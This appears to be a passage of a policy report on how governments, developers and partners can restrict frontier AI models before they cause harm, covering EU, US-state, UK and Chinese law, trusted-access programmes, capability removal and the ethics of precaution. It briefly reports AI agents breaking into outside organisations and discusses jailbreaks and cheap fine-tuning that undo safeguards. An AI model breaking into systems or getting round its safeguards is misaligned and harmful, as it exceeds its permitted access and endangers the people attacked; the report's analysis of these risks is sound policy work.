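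In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), but it has not announced any such measure. In October it emerged that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

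*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, which a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls a structural gap. The gap matters less for third-party misuse, because outsiders usually can't use a model until its developer releases it. But it could make a dangerous release harder to stop in advance. The Commission could cite Article 55, which mentions risks from development, and its interim power to keep a model off the market. The developer could reply that it hasn't broken any duty yet.

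### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company sells access to a hosted model across the EU. It trained the model with more than 10^25 operations, so the Article 55 duties apply. Biologists then discover that a simple jailbreak gets the model to give a person with basic training serious help towards a known biological weapon.

They tell the scientific panel, which sends the AI Office a reasoned alert under Article 90. Convincing answers from the model might be enough for an alert, since the panel only needs a reason to suspect a concrete risk. The AI Office then asks the company for its own test results under Article 91. If the results show that the company saw the problem and released the model anyway, they could also be evidence that it broke its duty to reduce the risk.

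The next step is the Article 92 evaluation. A good one would check whether the jailbreak works reliably, whether experts consider the advice correct, and how much more help the model gives than the internet or an older model. The company might argue that if older models give the same help, the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and so isn't systemic. The Commission could answer that a newer model gives the help more reliably, or to more people. It doesn't have to wait for a laboratory trial like the one in Boston.

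If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require stronger safeguards under Article 93. The company might offer to add a new classifier and limit detailed virology answers to vetted laboratories, and the Commission could make that offer binding. If the classifier failed or the company refused to act, the Commission could request that the company restrict or recall the model. The company would normally have ten working days to respond under Article 94, and it could be fined under Article 101 if it ignored the request.

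The Commission could move faster if the advice were already spreading. It might order the model off the EU market at once, on the ground that the company appeared to have neglected its duty to reduce the risk. That would be difficult if the company had tested the model carefully and the jailbreak was new, because a developer can comply with the Act and still miss a weakness. The Commission could then use Article 93 and skip the advance hearing because the case was urgent, but it would still want the results of an evaluation first.

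Either measure would apply only in the EU. Unless the company withdrew the model worldwide, attackers elsewhere could keep using it, as could attackers in the EU who disguised their location. A recall would be even less effective if the company had published the model's weights.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and report on their risk assessments when they release a model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

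The law counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers cyber attacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step may fall outside the definition. The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, which is a rough test of marginal risk.

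California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, for example if a developer publishes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework. The law does not let officials halt a release because a model is too dangerous. The closest substitute is that a company breaks the law if it releases a model above a level of risk that its framework promised not to exceed, but the company decides what to promise. A jailbreak like Amazon's would probably not count as a critical safety incident, since it caused no injury.

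New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53, and their amendments removed the ban. The amended law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

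State laws may also start to cover models before release. Huxiu notes that SB 53 counts the computing used to retrain a model, and that an Illinois measure expressly covers development. But the main disclosure duties still apply when a developer releases a model, so officials have little time to object beforehand.

### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given California a way to stop a release. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure.

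The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, an order to stop breaking the law. The court could generally have imposed large penalties only after a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it could have issued an injunction earlier. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within days, or even hours, and hold a fuller hearing later. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, so a company could not have claimed that it was unable to comply.

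In addition to SB 53's fines, California's general business law already lets the Attorney General ask courts for injunctions against unlawful practices. An injunction's effect depends on what the underlying law prohibits. Under SB 53, it would probably require a company to publish a missing report or follow its framework, whereas under SB 1047 it could have kept the model off the market.

A judge would also have decided the case, rather than the officials who wanted the restriction. The Attorney General would have had to show an unreasonable risk, and the developer could have presented its own tests. This process would have been slower than an export-control letter, although not necessarily by much. Newsom objected more to the bill's choice of models than to letting courts intervene. He said it singled out large, expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that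 it applied regardless of whether anyone used the models in risky settings.

### The United Kingdom and China

No British authority has a specific power to stop a model's release because of misuse risk. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order them to do anything, so it could not have blocked Fable 5's launch even if its tests had found a serious flaw. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026.

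Ministers would have to adapt other laws. The Export Control Act 2002 lets them control transfers of technology abroad, including technology that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. As with the American order, it is unclear whether using a hosted model counts as a transfer, and the Act would not stop a release within Britain. In a serious emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations that could in principle prohibit a service. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws may not be enough. A confirmed plot to use a model in an attack might justify such regulations, but a worrying benchmark score would not. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case.

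China regulates AI services under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this lets the Cyberspace Administration of China delay a chatbot's launch. Officials can suspend a service if its provider seriously breaches the rules or refuses to correct a breach. They can also have a foreign service blocked if it doesn't comply.

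The measures focus on content that threatens state security or social stability, rather than on how much a model helps an attacker. Officials could treat instructions for a biological weapon as unlawful content, and the measures also invoke China's cybersecurity law. But they apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research that isn't offered to the public there. They therefore suit chatbots much better than model weights that a Chinese company publishes for download worldwide.

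### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Evidence required | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to restrict or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate | No separate test; mitigation needs serious concern after an evaluation | Probably weeks or months | EU courts |
| EU interim order | Urgent risk of serious damage | Apparent breach of the AI Act | Potentially days | Prompt review, then EU courts |
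| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Failure to disclose, report or follow the law's other duties | Proof of the violation | No power to stop a dangerous release | State courts |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Enough to persuade a judge; less for a temporary order | Potentially days | Higher state courts |
| UK emergency regulations | Serious emergency, under way or about to happen | Urgent need that existing law may not meet | Potentially hours | Parliament's vote and judicial review |
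| Chinese suspension | Serious or uncorrected breach of the rules | Officials' own finding | Potentially immediate | Administrative review or a lawsuit |

None of these laws requires an uplift trial. The EU comes closest to requiring technical evidence, because the Commission must evaluate a model before demanding mitigation because of systemic risk. The Commission could issue an interim order with less evidence, in principle almost as quickly as Lutnick's letter arrived. But it would have to state its exact grounds and hear the developer's case soon afterwards, whereas Anthropic says it received no specific details.

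The Commission could not have used any of these powers against Fable 5 in June, seven weeks before enforcement began. If the same events happened today, Amazon's report could justify a request for documents and probably an evaluation. An immediate ban would be harder to defend, because a single successful jailbreak does not show that a developer neglected its duties, particularly when the developer tested the model extensively before launch.

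## Who besides a government can restrict a model?

A developer can restrict its own model without a statute, because it owns the weights and can generally choose its customers. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from refusing to sell. The developer's business partners have narrower rights, mostly under contracts. A cloud company can stop hosting a model, an investor can decline to invest more, and a customer can stop using the product. Ownership is a weaker justification for a restriction when other people need the product to defend themselves.

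### Withholding a model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that others would soon have similar abilities. The company wanted defenders to use the model first, so it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

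The partners used the model to search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws. Anthropic had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainers, who fixed it before the company described it publicly. Repairs like this also protect people without access to the model, once they install the update.

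Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the main difficulty had become checking and fixing them. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose those for which a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

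Withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. The developer also decides when to release the model. On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. It launched Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, or decided that classifiers with a wide margin for error were good enough, but no law required it to explain what had changed.

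Some people suspected that the announcement was a marketing tactic. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company publicised the model's dangers while withholding it. The comparison is fair as a warning about motives, but AISI's tests of Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's caution more than a company's word alone would have.

### Trusted access

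A trusted-access programme lets in many more people than a hand-picked list, but the developer has to check them. OpenAI began its programme for security work in February 2026. By April it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). People who pass an identity check get versions of existing models that refuse fewer security requests. Those who provide more evidence that they are defenders can ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI still forbids trusted users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

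Anthropic already ran a similar programme with a single level of access. In October it expanded this to three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
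| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Higher tiers require more evidence. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work. The first Glasswing list would have left out a small hospital's only technician, who can now apply for the Defense tier as an individual.

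These checks can establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do later. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its current programme, that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's login, would get a more permissive model than the public has. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep records of their use so that it can look for abuse. It also requires any digital keys they use to connect to the model to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key would work.

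### Removing skills during training

Trusted access works only while the developer controls the weights. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it tried to limit the model's hacking skills beforehand. It built the model by training an older one, Kimi K3, much further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

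Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The models received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, while Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

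The effect was probably small because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that learns to repair the Linux kernel also learns much of what it needs to attack the kernel. The removal also couldn't affect anything K3 had already learned.

Moonshot's stated aim was also limited. It did not want an open-weight model to be better at hacking than the best closed ones, and it argued that open access helps people who maintain old code that rarely gets a security review. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that by Moonshot's count, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The removal therefore lowered the Moonshot model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it.

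Independent tests by AISI in December found that Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed about as well as Mythos 5 on new simulated company networks, which had no active defenders. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi took over the smallest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. AISI notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so Moonshot can still say that it trails the best closed models. But anyone can now download a model with roughly the ability that Anthropic gave only to vetted users in June.

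Users can also try to restore the missing material by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on data they choose. The best evidence on this comes from biology, where *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, over ten times more than models given safeguards after training.

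Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable text could undo that protection for less than $100. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences, and fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

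A newer method makes removed knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a small model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. Restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to a $100 attack, it would still cost only about $2,000. Finding the right data and knowing how to use it may be bigger obstacles for an attacker than paying for computing.

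### Hosts, investors and customers

Anthropic sells its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of these cloud companies stopped offering a model, customers could get it elsewhere, so the restriction would be fairly mild. It would be much more serious if the developer also relied on that company's computers to run its models.

The platforms that host a model also influence its safeguards. Anthropic restricts its verification programme on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings about misuse. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models on outside platforms because it may know less about who the users are and what they want.

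Investors normally can't switch a model off, but they can pressure the developer's managers or refuse further funding. A customer can stop its staff from using the model and remove it from its products. These rights are easy to justify because they cover each partner's own money, equipment or business.

A partner can have a much larger effect by reporting a flaw to the government, as Amazon reportedly did before the June order. Amazon didn't need a contractual right to do this, because anyone may report a danger.

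Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's investor, cloud host and "now regulator". "Regulator" overstates its role, because the Commerce Department issued the order. But Amazon did have a conflict of interest. It develops its own AI models, so it could gain if a competitor's model disappeared, but as an investor and host it could also lose money. iFeng's *AI安全还是商业背刺？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, considers a commercial plot less plausible than a third interest, which is avoiding the cost of defending Amazon's cloud business against AI-assisted attacks.

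These interests conflict, so we can't infer from them why Amazon spoke up. Other companies pose the same problem. Microsoft hosts Anthropic's models and was a Glasswing partner, but it has launched a competing security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Few companies can afford to host frontier models, and several of those that can also build their own.

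A partner with a conflict of interest can still report a correct finding, and others can check it by repeating the technical test, as Anthropic did when it gave Amazon's tasks to older models. The partner's motive matters more when it tells officials how urgent the danger is or what they should do about it, because outsiders can't easily check that advice. Officials therefore have good reason to ask what the partner stands to gain, and to have someone without a stake repeat the test before they act.

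### The objection to private gatekeepers

By choosing its Glasswing partners, Anthropic also decided who would have to defend themselves without Mythos Preview. The launch partners included two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to use weaker tools. They also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic's models. Anthropic had good reasons to choose companies whose software so many people use, but the businesses it left out had no independent body to complain to.

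RUSI calls the standards for access fragmented and ad hoc, and reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, but it still writes them and decides who meets them.

Anthropic's October rules address one complaint by setting out what applicants have to prove. They do less about appeals, since a rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier, so a European company that tests power grids could need approval from a foreign company and a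 foreign government.

The main argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they know their models best and can act fastest. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when no US law required it to, four months before the European Commission could enforce its rules on such models. A developer can also see which requests its classifiers block and adjust the classifiers within days.

Developers' knowledge of their models has limits. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's launch did not reveal the technique that Amazon's researchers found within days of the launch. A developer can also know its model well without knowing which water company most needs help. Speed is a good reason to let developers make the first decision, but it doesn't justify denying excluded users an independent review afterwards.

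Governments can also influence private decisions. On 8 December, Anthropic announced a ban on all customers using Claude to help break encryption. Martin notes that this followed reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to curb such research. A researcher who loses access this way can't easily tell whether the company or the agency is responsible, and has no published order to challenge.

### Models behind closed doors

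People may still be using a model that isn't available to the public. For two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, almost no one had access except the company's staff and chosen partners. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Vetting outside users doesn't prevent misuse by a developer's own employees or theft of the weights.

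The public is less restricted now than it was in April. On a test of scientific research, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restrictions mainly affect cybersecurity and biology, and vetted life scientists can apply for access through a separate programme. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws, so they can benefit from the model's skills without being able to direct it.

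This arrangement depends on Anthropic continuing to offer a public version. It also leaves outsiders with little information about models that developers have not announced. The June executive order on AI gives the government a voluntary early look at some of them, but *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) notes that officials may never publish the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify. The public might then not know that a model exists or who is using it.

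## Is it right to restrict a model before it has caused harm?

Restricting a model before it has caused harm is easiest to defend when the possible loss is huge and permanent, and the measure is likely to work and imposes little burden. Officials have the weakest case when they are guessing at the danger but the restriction is certain to burden lawful users. Most disputes fall between these extremes because nobody knows how likely an attack is.

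### Why act before an attack

The usual alternative to restriction is liability, which leaves the model available but can make the developer pay for harm afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, legal economists hold that liability exists mainly to prevent harm, by giving people an incentive to take care.

Liability works poorly for a mass-casualty attack. Damages can't bring back the dead, and the developer could not pay them in full. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules. By that measure, an epidemic that killed a million people would cause a loss of about $10 trillion, far more than any AI company owns. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a developer worth $50 billion no more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one, because it would lose everything in either case.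 Compulsory insurance would increase the amount that could be paid, but insurers can go bankrupt too.

Victims who sued would also normally have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model, which is difficult if the attacker also used textbooks, search engines and other chatbots.

The developer may also be able to prevent the harm most cheaply. One classifier on its servers covers every user, while thousands of hospitals and water companies would each have to strengthen their own defences. But this depends on the attack. A company that sells synthetic DNA may be better placed to stop someone from making a virus, because it can refuse a suspicious order without affecting students who ask a chatbot about biology. The cost argument is therefore stronger for safeguards, which are often cheap, than for a suspension.

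### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that uncertainty about a danger should not stop people from guarding against it. It comes mainly from environmental policy and has many versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

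Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a list of four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. They have quite different consequences for an AI model:

| Version | General rule | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Officials can require tests without proof that the model helps attackers |
| Margin of safety | Limits sit below the level at which harm appears | Classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless |
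| Best available technology | People who create an uncertain risk must use the best precautions, unless they show there is no appreciable risk | Every developer must use the strongest known safeguards |
| Prohibitory | The activity must stop, unless its supporters show there is no appreciable risk | The model stays off the market until its developer proves it safe |

Sunstein finds weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible but argues that strong versions give no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, officials might suspend a model because it could help a criminal break into hospital computers, but the suspension could also stop a hospital's technicians from finding a flaw before a criminal does. Applied consistently, a strong version would forbid both the model and its suspension.

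Precaution also has political risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for frontier AI, lists several: rules may burden small and open-source developers most, large companies may capture the regulator, the state may abuse its powers, and development may move to countries with weaker rules.

According to Sunstein, people overlook the contradiction because they consider only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and often ignore how unlikely those dangers are. An engineered epidemic is much easier to picture than a flaw that a hospital missed because it lacked the right software.

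The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the standard reply that Sunstein attacks an unusually extreme version of the precautionary principle. His argument works only if any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and if acting is typically about as dangerous as not acting. Most versions apply only to severe dangers. The dangers of acting and not acting are also often unequal. Governments that waited for proof that asbestos causes lung disease allowed far more harm than early controls would have caused. Even if this reply is right, officials still have a duty to check that a precaution doesn't increase the overall danger.

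Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends shifting the burden of proof, partly because it makes companies responsible for researching the risks of their products. This is a good argument for making AI developers test their models, since they have the models, the money and the staff. It is a weaker argument for making them prove safety, because no developer can prove that nobody will ever find a jailbreak. US officials have reportedly demanded safeguards that no one could bypass, a standard that would keep every current frontier model off the market.

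### Responsibility for other people's crimes

Even if a restriction would work, it may seem unfair to restrict a company for something a criminal might do. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, describes a common reaction to lawsuits over other people's crimes, which is that the mugger is to blame, not someone more remote who was merely careless. Defendants in these cases can make powerful arguments that they had no duty to protect the victim, or that the criminal's act broke the causal link between their conduct and the injury.

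Lawyers call an act that breaks the chain of causation a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. In the classic account by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, responsibility for a result usually passes from the first person to a later one if the later person is an adult whose act was free, deliberate and informed. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on psychology experiments to argue that this matches how people ordinarily think about causes.

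Courts don't consistently hold that a person's free choice breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier act and the harm. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, Britain's highest court held that a man who supplied drugs had not caused the death of an adult who chose to inject them. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) objects that an addict craving the next dose is an odd example of free choice. It also points to cases in which judges mainly asked whether the later act was foreseeable.

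A person can be responsible for someone else's crime if they should have foreseen it and guarded against it. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Johnston v. Harris* quotes a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that a crime does not end a person's liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made their conduct negligent. For example, a landlord who carelessly leaves a front door unlocked where robberies are common can't escape liability just because the robber chose to walk in.

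AI developers foresee misuse, since they train models to refuse dangerous requests and publish assessments of the risk. But a developer is negligent only if it also takes less care than it reasonably should. Negligence would be difficult to show if a company spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards and missed one weakness, and much easier if it knew about a serious jailbreak and ignored it.

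### Two Supreme Court cases

American courts have been reluctant to treat suppliers as accomplices. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for aiding and abetting the attack. They argued that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but did too little to remove it.

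The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The companies had mostly failed to act, and the family had identified no legal duty to cut off customers who used their services illegally.

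Two years later, the court applied the same reasoning to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers for supplying dealers who sold to traffickers working for drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, unless they knowingly broke a gun-sale law and this caused the harm. So Mexico tried to show that the manufacturers had aided the dealers' illegal sales. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Justice Elena Kagan (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that they had not. The manufacturers probably knew that some dealers broke the law, and they could have done more to stop them, but she called this indifference rather than assistance.

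Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It offered him discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even after officials warned that doctors were using the pharmacy to supply illegal drugs. The court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had actively promoted the crime.

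A developer that offers the same model to everyone and tries to block misuse looks more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. It would look more like the pharmacy if it sought extra business from an account after police had warned that the user was planning an attack. The comparison with Twitter is imperfect, though, because social networks mostly pass on what other people write, whereas a model writes a new answer to the attacker's question. Both decisions concerned accomplice liability under particular statutes, so neither settles whether a victim could sue an AI developer for ordinary negligence.

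The cases give even less support to the view that governments should leave suppliers alone. The justices relied partly on the absence of a legal duty, and a legislature can create one. In a separate opinion in the gun case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed that Congress wanted elected representatives, not courts, to decide what gun makers must do. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts *Taamneh* with the court's broad reading of the "material support" law in *Holder*. Congress can therefore ban some kinds of help even when the helper would not be an accomplice to an attack.

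### Prevention without guilt

Speed limits and licensing rules apply to even the most careful people because they are meant to prevent harm, not to punish past conduct. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares frontier AI training to rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments, for which regulators require assurance in advance that the risks are low. Under its proposal, developers would first have to tell the government about planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval. None of these requirements implies that a developer has done anything wrong.

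Many philosophers accept that a government may limit people's freedom in order to prevent harm to others, if the harm is severe and probable and the measure is proportional. Supporters of precaution extend this to severe harms that are scientifically plausible, even if nobody can estimate their probability. Restricting an AI model extends the idea further, because the developer and nearly all the affected users do not intend to harm anyone.

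Officials can impose a preventive restriction on less evidence than they would need for a conviction, because the restriction isn't a punishment. Its only justification is the harm it prevents, so officials can't defend it by arguing that the company deserves it, and they should lift it once it no longer prevents enough harm. In the June dispute, Sacks's complaint that Amodei refused to cooperate was relevant if it meant that Anthropic would leave a dangerous flaw unfixed, but it wasn't evidence of how dangerous the flaw was.

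### A rule for deciding

One way to judge whether a restriction prevents enough harm is to compare its expected benefit with its cost. The government should restrict the model if:

**(fall in attack probability) × (loss from an attack) > cost of the restriction**

In an example with invented figures, an attack would cause a loss of $2 billion, and without a restriction there is a 0.5% chance of one in the coming year. Restricting the model for the year would cost $5 million, including the cost to lawful users.

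| Invented example | Restriction with a small effect | Restriction with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack without it | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of attack with it | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Fall in probability | 0.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Expected benefit | $2 million | $8 million |
| Cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Decision | Do not restrict | Restrict |

A restriction that costs $5 million is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a $2 billion attack by more than 0.25 percentage points. This means it must prevent, on average, more than one attack for every 400 times officials impose it. Multiplying the whole 0.5% probability by $2 billion gives $10 million, but that overstates the benefit because it includes attacks that would happen anyway, for example because the attacker switches to another model.

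The fall in probability also has to be net of any increase in the risk of other attacks. Suppose the more effective restriction took the model away from defenders, which raised the chance of some other $2 billion attack by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit would drop from $8 million to $4 million, and the restriction would no longer be worthwhile.

### When nobody knows the probability

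For most real decisions, officials have no reliable estimate of how much a restriction would reduce the probability of an attack. There is no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate one from, and uplift trials measure success at particular tasks, not how many people will attempt an attack. If experts' estimates of the reduction ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 percentage points, the expected benefit in the invented example would range from $200,000 to $10 million. Officials could then justify either decision under the rule, depending on which expert they believed.

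Comparing a restriction's cost with the losses it might prevent is less reliable when those losses are extreme. If an attack would cost $2 trillion instead of $2 billion, a $5 million restriction would be worthwhile even if it lowered the probability of an attack by only one in 400,000. Nobody can tell such a small change from no change, so an official could use this reasoning to defend almost any restriction. A developer could reply that its model has a one-in-400,000 chance of helping scientists stop an equally bad epidemic.

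Some philosophers would replace the calculation with maximin, a rule that ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for general use. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and the other yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because 6 is better than 5, even if the second is almost certain to yield 15.

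The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

An engineered epidemic could meet the first and third conditions, and perhaps the fourth. The second is much harder to meet when a model helps people develop medicines or protect hospitals, since few people would consider those gains unimportant. The restriction also has to rule out the worst outcome. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, an epidemic remains possible with or without the restriction, so maximin gives no reason to impose it.

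A limit on detailed advice about dangerous viruses comes closest to meeting Gardiner's conditions, because most users would lose very little. A complete suspension usually doesn't meet them. Even without reliable probabilities, officials can calculate how much a restriction would have to reduce the risk of an attack to justify the losses it causes, then ask whether the evidence makes a reduction that large believable.

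### How much evidence to wait for

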